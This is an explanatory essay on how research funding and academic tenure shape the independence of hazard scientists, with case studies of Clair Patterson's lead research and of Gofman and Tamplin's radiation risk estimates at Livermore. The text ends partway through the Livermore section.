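# Public research funding and academic tenure as supports for independent hazard science

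## What makes a hazard researcher independent

Hazard science is research into whether a product, substance or technology harms people or the environment. Toxicologists study animals and cells, epidemiologists study records of illness and death, and atmospheric chemists study air samples. A finding of harm usually damages someone's interests. A manufacturer may lose a market, or a government agency may lose a programme it exists to promote. Most of the scientists who showed that leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (the refrigerant and spray-can gases that destroy ozone) and fine soot were dangerous received government money or held university posts, and supporters of public research often credit the findings to that support.

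A hazard researcher is independent, in a strict sense, when nobody with a stake in the result can cut off their salary, research funding or access to what they study. Public funding alone does not guarantee this, because a public body can also have a stake. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear energy from 1946 to 1975, also funded much university chemistry.

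### What the work requires, and who can take it away

A toxicologist who suspects that a plastic additive disrupts hormones needs a salary for the length of the study and separate funding, often larger, for technicians, animals and measuring instruments. She also needs the additive, blood samples from exposed workers, or the manufacturer's records of who handled it, and she needs the freedom to publish what she finds. Several parties may control what she needs, and the loss of any one of these things can end the study.

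| Arrangement | Salary | Staff and instruments | Material or data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured university post | The university, for cause and after a hearing, or in a financial emergency | Outside funders, when a grant ends; the university, which allots laboratory space | Whoever owns the material | Nobody, unless the researcher signed a contract that restricts it |
| Soft money at a university | The funder, by not renewing; the university, by letting the appointment lapse | The same funder | Whoever owns the material | Usually nobody, though the next grant is at risk |
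| National laboratory post | The laboratory's managers, or the agency behind them | The agency, through the programme budget | The agency, which often owns the facility and the data | The managers or the agency, through review or secrecy rules |
| Industry contract | The sponsor, by ending the contract | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor, where the contract gives it ownership or approval |

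Soft money pays for salary or research costs through grants and contracts that the researcher must win again when they expire. Hard money comes from a university's tuition, endowment and state support. A funder that dislikes a soft-money researcher's results can turn down her next application without having to dismiss anyone. Since most applications to the large public funders fail anyway, she will struggle to prove why hers did.

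A national laboratory is one that a government owns or funds and directs toward its own programmes. Its scientists may have instruments that no university could afford, but a single agency controls their salaries, equipment, data and, for secret work, permission to publish. A dispute with that agency puts all of these at risk at once. An industry contract concentrates power in much the same way, though terms vary considerably. Many universities refuse clauses that let a sponsor block a paper, while commercial testing laboratories commonly treat results as the client's property.

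Tenure separates control of a researcher's job from control of research money. Clair Patterson, the geochemist who documented industrial lead pollution, lost oil-industry research money but kept his post at the California Institute of Technology. However, this separation depends on the rules that protect a tenured researcher's salary, and those rules are narrower than many people outside universities think.

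### How tenure works

Tenure is an academic appointment without an end date, which the university can terminate only for stated causes and after a hearing. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of college administrators agreed on the usual American rules in 1940. These rules are not law, but they bind a university that writes them into its contracts or handbooks, as many have done. Judges also consult them as evidence of what professors and universities normally expect of each other. Tiede (2022), in *AAUP Report Offers Snapshot of Tenure Practices and Policies*, reports that 87 percent of four-year US institutions have a tenure system.

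Under the AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, new academics serve a probationary period of at most seven years. They have full academic freedom during probation, but the university can decline to continue the appointment if it gives a year's notice. After probation, the university may end the appointment only for "adequate cause", retirement for age, or a genuine financial emergency. If the facts are in dispute, the accused must receive the charges in writing, may bring an adviser to act as counsel, and may speak before every body that judges the case. Both a faculty committee and the governing board should consider the case if possible. When the charge is incompetence, other scholars must testify. A professor dismissed for reasons other than "moral turpitude" should receive at least a year's salary.

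The statement also provides for "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", but qualifies this for paid research, which should be based on an understanding with the university. A professor who studies a hazard under a company contract is therefore only partly protected, so the contract's terms on publication matter.

A recent Californian case, though it concerned protest and not research, shows how much depends on who makes the final decision after a hearing. *A Big Win for Academic Freedom* (Reichman, 2026) describes the dismissal of Sang Hea Kil, a tenured professor of justice studies at San Jose State University who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. A faculty committee found that she had broken one university policy in two incidents, but it called the case for dismissal "meager" and declined to impose any sanction. The university's president still dismissed her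 in November 2025. An arbitrator then heard the case over five days and ordered her reinstatement in June 2026. Reichman, a former chair of the AAUP's committee on academic freedom, counts this as a major victory, but the faculty hearing alone did not save Kil's job. She won because her union's agreement gave her binding arbitration, which the 1940 rules do not require, and she was out of her post for almost seven months.

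Universities can dismiss tenured researchers for proven research misconduct. In 2025, after an internal investigation concluded that business professor Francesca Gino's work relied on falsified data, which she denied, Harvard revoked her tenure (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star business professor*). Gino sued, and *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for the university on counts that included breach of contract. Universities need this power because fabricated hazard data would do real damage. But opponents of a finding can also threaten a researcher's salary by alleging misconduct, so the protection tenure gives depends on how fair the inquiry is. Legislatures can also change the rules, as Indiana's recently did.

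### What tenure leaves out

Tenure protects a researcher's appointment but does not oblige the university to pay for assistants, instruments or experiments. At medical schools, where many toxicologists and epidemiologists work, it may not even protect the whole salary.

Eight tenured scientists at Tufts University's medical school tested these limits in court. One of them, Ana Soto, is a reproductive toxicologist whose research includes bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Henry H. Wortis & others vs. Trustees of Tufts College* (Kafker, 2024), the opinion of Massachusetts's highest court, describes how Tufts required tenured laboratory scientists, from 2017, to bring in half of their salaries from outside. The university could cut the base pay of those who fell short by up to ten percent a year and reduce them in steps to half-time. Soto's salary fell about 30 percent, from $214,569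 to $149,943, and the immunologist Henry Wortis's fell by nearly half. A separate policy tied laboratory space to the overhead payments from a researcher's grants, with the rate on a federal health grant as the standard.

The court held that the "economic security" promised in the tenure documents was a real but ambiguous contractual term, and it sent the salary claims back for more evidence about custom and expectations. The professors lost on laboratory space. Kafker wrote that tenure gave them freedom to choose their research but no claim on particular university-owned space, and Tufts was still offering other space to anyone who applied for grants. Two years later the professors won their case over the changed terms of employment, according to TaxProf Blog's *This round to the profs, BUT??* (2026), which relied on a Boston Globe report.

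Tufts adopted these policies because its medical school was running a $6 million deficit, and nobody suggested that it wanted to punish a finding. The policies still weaken independence. If half of a tenured salary depends on outside money, funders hold part of the power that tenure was supposed to keep from them. The overhead rule adds to this pressure because private foundations commonly pay lower overhead than the federal government does, so a scientist could win foundation money for a hazard study and still lose the lab space to do it.

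Tufts was not unusual. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) surveyed all 126 accredited US medical schools in 2008, and every one replied. AAMC's *The Relationship between Tenure and Guaranteed Salary for U.S. Medical School Faculty* (2010) reports that 119 offered tenure to laboratory scientists. At 45 of those, or 38 percent, tenure carried no financial guarantee, up from 24 percent of schools in 1999. Only seven guaranteed the full institutional salary. Among the 111 schools that offered tenure to clinical staff, 46 gave no financial guarantee and three guaranteed the full salary. A few used the phrase "tenure of title" for an honour with no right to pay. Hard money made up just 14.7 percent of medical school revenue at the time, which explains much of the schools' reluctance to guarantee salaries. These figures are old, but the trend has not obviously reversed. AAMC's *Tenure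 is declining in U.S. medical schools* reports that many schools have limited or eliminated the guarantee over the past 20 years.

AAUP's *Data Snapshot* reports that about 14 percent of medical school teaching staff held full-time tenured posts in autumn 2023, down from 23 percent in 2002. Another 12 percent were on the tenure track. These figures include many practising doctors, so they overstate the lack of tenure in hazard research. AAMC reports that 64 percent of doctorate-holding scientists working full-time in medical schools' basic science departments were tenured or on the tenure track in 2022, down from 78 percent in 1982. For many of them, though, tenure guarantees a title more than an income.

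### Grants and contracts

Tenure does not pay for experiments, so a hazard researcher's independence also depends heavily on the terms of public funding. The main distinction is between investigator-initiated grants and contracts.

An investigator-initiated grant is public money for a project that a scientist proposed and a government funder chose after other scientists reviewed it. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, the scientist writes the proposal, and the university submits it and legally receives the money if it is funded. A panel of outside scientists scores the proposal on merit, an advisory council gives a second opinion, and officials decide which of the well-scored proposals to fund, typically for up to five years. Officials receive progress reports, but they did not choose the research question and do not ordinarily approve the papers.

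Under a 1977 US law, an agency should use a contract when it is buying something for its own use, and a grant when it is supporting a wider public purpose. With a contract, the agency writes the specification, picks a supplier, may change the order and can usually end it for its own convenience. Contracts suit mission agencies, which are government bodies such as NASA or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that fund research to serve a task set by law. Mission agencies also award grants, so knowing who funded a scientist is not enough to tell whether the money came through a contract or a grant.

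A regulator that needs twenty years of air measurements can order them by contract, whereas a grant review panel may find the proposal dull. Grant reviewers also belong to the applicant's field and may share its assumptions. But until a grant expires, an official who might dislike the answer has less influence over the choice of question.

### Bisphenol A and the source of funding

If funders influence results, studies of the same substance should reach different findings depending on who paid for them. The best-known comparison involves bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics and food-can linings that imitates the hormone oestrogen. Researchers disagree about its effects at low doses, which European regulators have taken to mean less than 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Toxicologists traditionally assume that harm grows with the dose, and that they can therefore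 work out a safe level from tests at high doses. But hormones can have effects at low concentrations that disappear at higher ones.

In 2005 Frederick vom Saal, a biologist, and Claude Hughes published a commentary that sorted the animal studies of low-dose BPA by funder. By the count usually quoted from it, 94 of 104 government-funded studies reported a significant effect, and none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. *Bisphenol A* (2006), their reply to a critic, explains that the commentary was answering a report from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The American Plastics Council had paid for that report, which covered only 19 studies and judged the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak".

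Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If funding had nothing to do with results, the probability of all 11 industry studies being among the 21 that found no effect would be below one in a billion. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every study as independent, when some laboratories published several. Even with a generous allowance for this, the association between funder and result is very strong, but its cause is harder to determine.

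One objection is that the two groups contained different kinds of study. In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation and Risk Assessment*, Tyl (2009) defended BPA experiments that she had directed and that academic critics had attacked. Guideline studies follow a protocol in which regulators have prescribed the doses, group sizes and measured outcomes. Exploratory studies look for new effects, often in fewer animals. A laboratory that examines many outcomes in small groups will find more "significant" results, some of them false, and journals prefer to publish positive results. A simple count of studies gives one of eight mice the same weight as one of several hundred. It also treats any significant change as evidence against the chemical, whether or not the change harmed the animal.

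The objection also has a weakness, because a protocol written to detect changes in body and organ weight may miss a hormone's other effects. The European Food Safety Authority's 2023 *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health related to the presence of bisphenol A (BPA) in foodstuffs* partly attributes the controversy to a lack of studies designed to capture low-dose effects. A researcher quoted in *The Toxic Origins of Disease*, a 2007 magazine feature, accused industry of hiring laboratories with "no idea how to do the work" to repeat BPA experiments. That accusation comes from one side of the dispute, and vom Saal, who had published low-dose findings himself, was not neutral either.

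The count is therefore good evidence that funding and results are correlated, but it does not show much about why. A sponsor can produce a reassuring literature without falsifying anything, by choosing the protocol. The larger body of studies also does not necessarily determine the regulatory limit. Europe's tolerable daily intake was based on two rodent studies by Tyl and her colleagues in both 2007 and 2015, when government-funded papers already outnumbered them many times over. Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) were still asking for agreed criteria on which studies should count in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*.

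### Research before and after tenure

The case for tenure also rests on the claim that people with secure jobs take risks that others avoid. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has the largest dataset on this so far. It covers 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines who gained tenure between 2012 and 2015, and compares their publications in the five years before tenure with those in the five years after.

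Output rose steeply during probation and typically peaked the year before tenure. Afterwards it stayed near the peak in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, and declined in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. Very few people stopped publishing. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic, and nearly everyone also continued an old one.

The team measured novelty by looking at which earlier works a paper cited together. A paper counted as novel if its most unusual pairings occurred less often than chance would predict. Novelty tended to rise after tenure, while the share of "hit" papers, those in the most-cited 5 percent of their field and year, fell. That is roughly what one would expect if researchers were taking more risks. However, Tripodi and colleagues warn that the results are correlational, and novelty, unlike output, showed no sharp break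 at tenure. They also compared tenured academics with people from similar doctoral programmes who had gone to Europe, to US government organisations such as national laboratories, or into university posts without tenure. None of those groups had the same break in output, so the evidence linking tenure to the break in output is stronger than the evidence linking it to novelty.

The findings are encouraging for hazard science, but indirect. The study measures intellectual risk by how unusual a paper's reference list is. It does not measure the risk that a manufacturer, an agency or a university president will object to a toxicologist's work. Some of the most consequential hazard research, such as measuring the same pollutant for years with better instruments, is not novel by the study's definition. The sample also leaves out researchers who failed to get tenure, including any who failed because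 of what they had published. The fields in which output held up after tenure are those that depend on grants, so tenured scientists in them still needed outside funding.

### Four questions for any case

National statistics cannot show whether a particular scientist was free to report a particular danger. For that, four facts about the case are needed.

1. Who paid the salary, and could they stop paying it without giving a reason?
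2. Who paid for the work, meaning the staff, the instruments and the laboratory, and when did that money run out?
3. Who controlled access to the material, the data or the machine under study?
4. Who could stop the work or its publication?

The fourth answer is sometimes the same as one of the first three, but it can also be someone who funded none of the work, such as an official with the power to classify a report.

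## Lead: Clair Patterson at Caltech

The geochemist Clair Patterson (1922–1995) first measured the age of the Earth. He could analyse tiny amounts of lead without contaminating them, which later led him to conclude that industry had spread lead through the oceans, the air and the human body. Oil companies were paying for his laboratory when he traced lead in seawater to petrol, and by his account they then stopped funding him. He continued the work with public money. His career supports the case for several funders. It is much weaker evidence for tenure, because he held research appointments at Caltech until 1989 and had turned down a professorship.

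The main source on Patterson's research funding is *Clair C. Patterson* (Patterson, 1995), a long interview that Shirley Cohen recorded for Caltech's archives nine months before he died. The archivists warn in their online edition, *Clair Cameron Patterson Oral History Interview* (Patterson, 1995), that interviewees describe events from their own recollections. *Clair Cameron Patterson* (Tilton, 1998), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, draws on Patterson's letters and is more reliable on dates and findings. But Tilton had been Patterson's fellow student, so he was not a detached observer, and he did not discuss who paid for the research.

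### Dating the Earth with Atomic Energy Commission money

Patterson learned to use mass spectrometers, which separate atoms by weight, while working on the atomic bomb at Oak Ridge. After the war he took a doctorate at the University of Chicago under the chemist Harrison Brown. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the lead in a mineral reveals its age. Patterson and Tilton tested the method on zircon crystals from a granite whose age they already knew. They could therefore predict how much lead the crystals should contain, but Patterson kept finding more. He spent years tracing the excess to the laboratory, where almost everything he used carried industrial lead. He later found that even a visitor's hair could contaminate a clean room.

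The AEC had funded this work through Brown for about five years. In 1951 Patterson applied to the AEC in his own name for a fellowship to date the Earth from the lead in meteorites. As Patterson told it, the AEC replied that it had no interest in the age of the Earth. Brown rewrote the proposal under his own name, explaining how the work would be useful, and the AEC paid. When Brown moved to Caltech in 1952, he took Patterson with him and got more AEC money for a laboratory and a mass spectrometer. In 1953 Patterson isolated meteorite lead at Caltech, measured it on a colleague's instrument in Chicago, and calculated that the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old.

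Brown kept the AEC interested by arguing that ordinary granite could supply nuclear fuel. Patterson, who called these pitches "fibs", remembered a claim that the uranium in one ton of granite could replace 10,000 tons of coal. A ton of granite typically holds a few grams of uranium, equal to perhaps 15 tons of coal even if a reactor used every atom, so either Brown greatly exaggerated or Patterson misremembered the number. Patterson also said the grants would come to millions in 1995 dollars if multiplied by 20, but American consumer prices had risen only about sixfold since the mid-1950s.

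The AEC had no stake in the Earth's age, so it had no reason to suppress the answer. But as a mission agency, it wanted an explanation of how the work related to its mission. Patterson either could not or would not write that explanation, so his early independence depended heavily on a senior colleague who could.

### Oil money and lead in the sea

Patterson next wanted to use lead in ocean sediments to reconstruct how the continents had formed. Four or five years into the Caltech work, by Patterson's estimate, Brown persuaded a research fund run by a national consortium of oil companies that lead isotopes (atoms of lead with different weights) could help drillers identify layers of rock. The fund paid every year to run the laboratory. Patterson said the research "had nothing whatsoever to do with oil".

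Patterson used the sediments as a record of how much lead had passed through the oceans before industry. Plankton pick up dissolved lead from seawater, die and sink, and their remains form minerals on the sea floor. Weak acid releases this lead without disturbing the lead in the surrounding clay. Patterson could then use the age of each layer to work out how much dissolved lead had reached the bottom each year. In 1962 he and Tsaihwa Chow reported that people were now dispersing about 80 times as much lead each year as the ocean sediments were taking up. Tilton notes that the two men called their calculation provisional because much of the data was scarce or imprecise.

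Patterson and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto tested this directly by lowering sampling bottles from a ship and measuring lead at different depths. They reported in 1963 that deep water held three to ten times less lead than surface water, the reverse of the pattern for most elements. Surface water takes a very long time to mix with the deep ocean, so an excess near the top suggests that the lead arrived recently. Patterson then extrapolated from his few Pacific and Atlantic profiles to the world's oceans and found that leaded petrol had released more than enough lead to explain the excess. Petrol could therefore be the source, though smelters might also have contributed.

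Patterson's account of what happened next is not entirely consistent. He said that the oil companies stopped paying after he published the petrol explanation. He also said that Brown distanced himself from him at this point and stopped getting the oil money. Elsewhere in the interview, he linked the end of their collaboration to Brown's move to Caltech's humanities division. Brown had always been the one who won the money, so the fund may have ended its support because of the finding, because Brown no longer asked for it, or for both reasons. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but the evidence of motive depends on Patterson's recollection.

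More seriously, Patterson said the oil companies "tried to block all my funding" and asked the AEC to end its remaining support. He said he had not known this at the time, and he did not say who told him later. He also did not say that the AEC complied. If the story is true, a sponsor tried to influence a public funder, which is a threat that separate funding sources are supposed to reduce.

Even the date of the break is uncertain. At one point in the interview Patterson blamed a paper about lead from petrol in the oceans, and at another he said the companies "really" turned on him over a paper about lead in people. The first sounds like his work of 1962 and 1963, and the second like his best-known paper, published in 1965.

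### The 1965 paper

Toxicologists at the time generally believed that industry had no more than doubled the lead in people's surroundings. In "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man", Patterson argued that bad measurements had misled them. Chemists had analysed prehistoric samples for comparison, but much of the lead they reported had come from their own laboratories, which made the distant past look almost as polluted as the present. Patterson added up the lead entering the environment from petrol, solder, paint and pesticides, and estimated that many Americans had over 100 times the natural level in their blood. That put them within about a factor of two of the level at which doctors expected symptoms of poisoning.

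Patterson explained in the interview how he had concluded that people carried about 100 times too much lead. Living things need calcium, and they filter out similar but poisonous metals, such as barium, as calcium passes from rock to plants to animals. Studies of fallout from atomic bomb tests had tracked this filtering. He found that the ratio of barium to calcium was about 100 times lower in people than in rocks, while the ratio of lead to calcium was about the same in both. If the body and the food chain filter lead as they filter barium, people should have carried about 100 times less lead than they did.

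Patterson assumed in this argument that lead behaves like barium, and he admitted that he had used other people's poor measurements of lead in bone. Later evidence suggested that he had guessed too low. In 1979 he and two colleagues reported that modern people had 700 to 1,200 times as much lead in their bones as Peruvians who had died 1,600 years earlier, but that the amount of barium had not changed.

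Robert Kehoe, the best-known American authority on industrial lead poisoning, called Patterson more a zealot than a scientist. Another toxicologist, Herbert Stockinger, complained of "rabble rousing" and cited a World Health Organization meeting at which 15 nations had agreed that lead in blood and urine had not changed significantly in two decades. That objection was weaker than it sounds, because lead levels could have stayed flat since the 1940s and still been 100 times higher than in prehistoric people.

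Patterson told the journal's editor that he had written the paper reluctantly and looked forward to leaving the subject. In 1995 he insisted to an interviewer that environmental concerns had not driven him at all. But in October 1965 he wrote to the governor of California, accusing the state's health department of doing too little about lead, and to Senator Edmund Muskie, whose subcommittee handled air and water pollution. The governor's office politely dismissed him. A second attempt succeeded after Harrison Brown's wife Rudd, a state official, assured the governor's staff that "Patterson is not a nut". In July 1966 the governor signed a bill ordering hearings and air quality standards.

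### Who paid for the polar ice

If leaded petrol and smelters had polluted the air, old snow should contain less lead than new snow. In Greenland and Antarctica each year's snow buries the last, so a deep enough shaft gives a dated record. Wearing acid-cleaned plastic suits and using clean saws, Patterson's teams cut blocks about two feet across from the walls of such shafts and shaved off the outer layers. They melted the ice in plastic containers and flew the water home. By 1970 they had found that modern Greenland snow contained over 100 times as much lead as snow from before the industrial revolution, and that most of the rise had occurred in the previous century. The increase in Antarctica was much smaller.

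This work was expensive, and Patterson had lost both his oil money and the colleague who wrote his proposals. He turned to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research. According to Patterson, its officials understood the science and knew that he had dated the Earth. He later got money from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The US military paid for transport, through army engineers in Greenland and the navy in Antarctica.

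He also found substitutes for Brown among scientists at other universities who were studying related questions. They wrote joint proposals with him, and he supplied measurements that nobody else could make. His share of the money covered his laboratory, his visiting researchers and his own salary. Under these arrangements, no single official could end all of his support by turning down one application, but he depended on other scientists finding him useful. He said that the proposals he wrote on his own usually failed.

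Patterson remembered this period poorly. When asked whether he had arranged the expeditions himself, he said that he could not remember how they had been financed and that "God must have arranged for me to get this money". He also named the International Geophysical Year among the government projects that supported him in the 1960s, but that programme ended in 1958, so he may have meant one of its successors. The interview is good evidence that several public bodies supported him, but not of how much each one paid or when.

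The lead industry could not refuse Patterson samples, because nobody owned the seawater or the polar snow. However, he could reach the ice only with government aircraft and crews, so the government could have ended his polar programme by refusing him a flight.

### Why almost nobody could check his figures

A chemist who measures lead must first run the procedure without a sample to find out how much lead the laboratory adds. Chemists call this amount the blank. In most laboratories the blank was far larger than the amount of lead Patterson was trying to measure, so they would mostly have measured their own contamination if they had tried to repeat his work. By his account, the "pure" water that other chemists used as their baseline contained 1,000 times as much lead as the polar snow.

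His later work on canned fish shows how badly this could mislead. Government fisheries laboratories had reported 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh albacore tuna and 700 in canned, so canning appeared to less than double the lead. In 1980 Patterson and Dorothy Settle reported 0.3 nanograms in fresh tuna and 1,400 in canned, more than 4,000 times as much. Tilton reports that when a fisheries laboratory analysed a fresh sample prepared at Caltech, it measured 20 nanograms, more than 60 times the Caltech figure. When the commissioner of food and drugs asked which other laboratories agreed with him, Patterson replied that scientists do not settle such matters by majority vote.

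Patterson thought others could not reproduce his snow measurements until about 1980, a delay he described as two decades. That is about right counting from the ocean work of 1962, but the main snow paper appeared in 1969, so the delay for the snow measurements was closer to one decade. Most of the chemists who caught up, from Britain, France, Australia and Japan, had trained in his laboratory, so they were not complete outsiders.

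In most hazard research, a second laboratory can take over if the first loses its funding, but in 1966 there was no second laboratory for Patterson's work. A gap of two or three years in his funding could have ended it and left the higher, contaminated figures as the accepted ones. Funders also had to decide without the successful replication they would usually have, and he was lucky that his reputation rested on a result that geochemists had already tried hard to overturn.

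Sceptics had some reason to hesitate, because a claim that only one laboratory can verify may be wrong. Some of Patterson's own numbers needed correcting, and later work with cleaner blanks sharply reduced his estimate for Antarctica. The best confirmation came after governments began to restrict leaded petrol. By 1991 scientists could report that lead in Greenland snow had fallen by a factor of 7.5 since 1971. Better laboratory technique cannot easily explain this fall, because chemists can analyse snow from different years by the same method.

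### His post at Caltech

Patterson kept his job through all of this, though it was not a tenured professorship. He came to Caltech as a research fellow in 1952, was a senior research associate from the 1970s until 1989, and then became a professor of geochemistry, according to *Obituaries* (1996) in the university magazine, Engineering & Science. The New York Times obituary, *Clair C. Patterson, Who Established Earth's Age, Is Dead at 73* (1995), also dates his full professorship to 1989. Neither obituary gives his title in 1965, but he must have held one of Caltech's research ranks.

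Those ranks were not necessarily junior. Caltech's 1965–66 catalogue lists research associates directly after full professors in biology and chemistry, and the chemistry list includes the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling. Research fellows come much further down. But a senior title is not the same as a right to a hearing before dismissal, and there is no sign that Patterson had that right. He added his salary to joint grant proposals, which suggests that grants paid at least part of it.

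Patterson said he was the only person who had ever turned down a professorship at Caltech. He refused it because he thought it wrong for scientists to seek tenure as a goal. He would have given young researchers 10 or 15 years of security, long enough to make fools of themselves without being fired, followed by regular review by other scientists, but he conceded that this scheme would not work. He accepted the title of professor only near the end of his career, when his colleagues asked him to.

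Robert Sharp, the chairman of the geology division, mainly protected Patterson in the 1960s. Sharp studied ice and snow, so he was well placed to judge the polar work. In the early 1960s, after Patterson had spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sharp raised his salary because he feared losing him. Patterson also said that Sharp "tried to protect me from the oil companies" and may have helped him with the NSF. Sharp had some standing to do so, since the catalogue lists him on the faculty's Academic Freedom and Tenure Committee that year. But this protection depended on one administrator's judgement, and a less sympathetic chairman could have let Patterson's appointment lapse without having to prove anything.

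Kehoe had the more conventional academic position, as a professor at the University of Cincinnati, but the lead industry paid for his laboratory. Tilton describes him as an employee of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for petrol, and credits him with safety procedures that kept the company from having to stop production. Patterson's job was less secure, but he was freer to say that leaded petrol was dangerous because, by the mid-1960s, the companies that sold it no longer funded him.

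### Claims of retaliation

Some popular accounts claim that the US Public Health Service ended a contract with Patterson after the 1965 paper. The claim is plausible, but no document supports it, and neither Patterson nor Tilton mentions such a contract. Patterson did recall support from the NIH, which was part of the Public Health Service, so he probably received money from the service at some point. One branch could still have dropped him before another began funding him. The service's officials also had reason to dislike him, because he told Muskie's subcommittee in June 1966 that public health agencies worked too closely with the lead industry.

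The same is true of the claim that industry pressed Caltech's trustees to get rid of him. The closest support is his remark about Sharp, which implies that some pressure reached the geology division. Patterson did not say who applied it or what they wanted, and did not mention trustees. A cancelled contract or a trustee's complaint would probably have left letters. The Caltech Archives' *Guide to the Papers of Clair C. Patterson, 1937-1995* lists 147 boxes, including his correspondence with Caltech colleagues, so historians may be able to settle both claims.

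Better evidence supports the claim that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, left Patterson off its lead panel. The council published *Airborne Lead in Perspective* in 1971 to guide the EPA. Tilton writes that the council excluded Patterson and that the panel largely ignored his work. He cites a 1975 book by the journalist Philip Boffey for the wider complaint that the panel had too many industry scientists and drew timid conclusions, but he gives no source for the exclusion itself. Patterson did not bring it up in 1995. Tilton is a credible witness that Patterson was absent, but it is harder to establish whether anyone deliberately kept him out.

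Despite the panel's report, the EPA announced in December 1973 that it would cut the lead in petrol by 60 to 65 percent in stages. In 1978 the council appointed Patterson to a new panel of 12. The majority accepted that lead in city air was 1,000 to 10,000 times the natural level, but asked for more research, including on lead's effect on intelligence, which Herbert Needleman was already studying in children. Patterson wrote a 78-page minority report arguing that the danger was clear enough to start removing lead from petrol, food cans, paint and glazes immediately.

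## Radiation: Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore

Patterson could replace a lost sponsor because several public bodies had reasons to pay for his measurements. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who studied the health effects of radiation at the Livermore laboratory in California, relied on the AEC for their staff and equipment, and the AEC also built nuclear weapons. In 1969 they argued that if everyone received the radiation dose the government allowed for the public, it would cause at least 16,000 extra cancer deaths a year. By the end of 1972, Tamplin had lost his staff and Gofman had lost his research money.

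The fullest first-hand account is *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995), which the Department of Energy, the AEC's eventual successor, recorded in December 1994. Gofman was still angry, and he was paraphrasing private conversations from more than 20 years earlier. Much of what follows about the motives of the AEC and the laboratory comes from him, their opponent, though he also reported several things that count in their favour.

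### A health division in a weapons laboratory

Gofman, a chemist and physician, had helped isolate plutonium for the atomic bomb and became a full professor at Berkeley in 1954. In 1962 the AEC asked Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons, to set up a biomedical division. Gofman said that John Foster, the laboratory's director, explained that bomb tests in Nevada had contaminated milk in Utah with radioactive iodine. Some commissioners hoped that biologists at Livermore would keep them from being caught unprepared again.

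Gofman distrusted the AEC because of how it had treated earlier critics of fallout, and at first he refused. Foster offered him a new building and about $3.5 million a year, with no grant applications to write. He also offered to get a letter from the university's president and regents promising that Gofman could return full-time to his professorship whenever he liked. Before signing, Gofman warned the AEC that he would not use secrecy rules to hide a danger from the public. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg, who had supervised Gofman's doctorate, replied, "Jack, all we want is the truth."

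The division started in 1963 and grew to between 125 and 150 people. For six years Gofman could disagree with the AEC without losing anything. Within three months of Gofman's arrival, Charles Dunham, the AEC's head of biology and medicine, asked him and five others to talk a colleague, Harold Knapp, out of publishing a paper. Knapp had calculated that some people in Utah had received about 100 times more radiation from iodine than the AEC had said was possible. The six found his work sound and advised him to publish it, which he did. In about 1965 Gofman told the laboratory's directors that a plan to dig a canal through Panama with 300 hydrogen bombs was "biological insanity". The physicist Edward Teller, who championed the plan, was unhappy, but nobody cut Gofman's budget.

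Trouble began when the division's work reached a wider audience. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed in Esquire that weapons tests had harmed 400,000 children. Tamplin calculated that the number could be no more than about 4,000 and wanted to publish this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which many non-specialists read. Gofman recalled that AEC officials did not object to the number but wanted it in a genetics journal. One of these officials was John Totter, a biochemist who directed the Division of Biology and Medicine from 1967 to 1972, according to the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Biochemist John Randolph Totter, Ph.D* (1995). Gofman accused him of wanting a whitewash and told him to go to hell.

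### How they reached 16,000 deaths

A rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for how much harm different kinds of radiation do. In 1969 federal guidance allowed the public an average of 0.17 rem a year from man-made sources other than medicine, or about 5 rems over 30 years. Natural radiation added about 0.1 rem a year. Officials had chosen the 5-rem figure mainly to limit genetic damage in future generations and had paid less attention to cancer.

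Gofman and Tamplin worked mostly from other people's studies of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and of patients who had received large doses of X-rays. Some were tuberculosis patients whose lungs had been X-rayed as many as 200 times, and who later developed breast cancer at many times the usual rate. Gofman and Tamplin estimated from these groups that each rem raised a person's risk of cancer by about 1 percent of its normal level. They assumed this held at low doses too, so a tenth of the dose would cause a tenth of the harm.

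The lower estimate assumes that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1 percent, so five rems would raise it by about 5 percent. Roughly 320,000 of the 200 million Americans died of cancer each year, so a 5 percent increase would add 16,000 deaths a year. If each rem raised the rate by 2 percent, the increase would be 32,000. Gofman remembered giving both figures in a 1969 talk to electrical engineers in San Francisco. He also recalled that, around the time of his Senate testimony later that year, he and Tamplin decided that 13,000 was a better number than 16,000.

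Totter called the work "ludicrous", and other AEC staff complained that the two men had not based their conclusions on their own experiments. Gofman asked whether they wanted him to bomb his own Hiroshima. The AEC's more serious objection relied on research on women who had swallowed radium while painting watch dials. Robley Evans of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reported no harm among those who received less than about 1,000 rads, a related unit of dose. If there was a safe threshold near that level, the permitted dose would kill nobody. Gofman and Tamplin (1969) called this reasoning a fallacy in *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, a reply they submitted to a Senate subcommittee.

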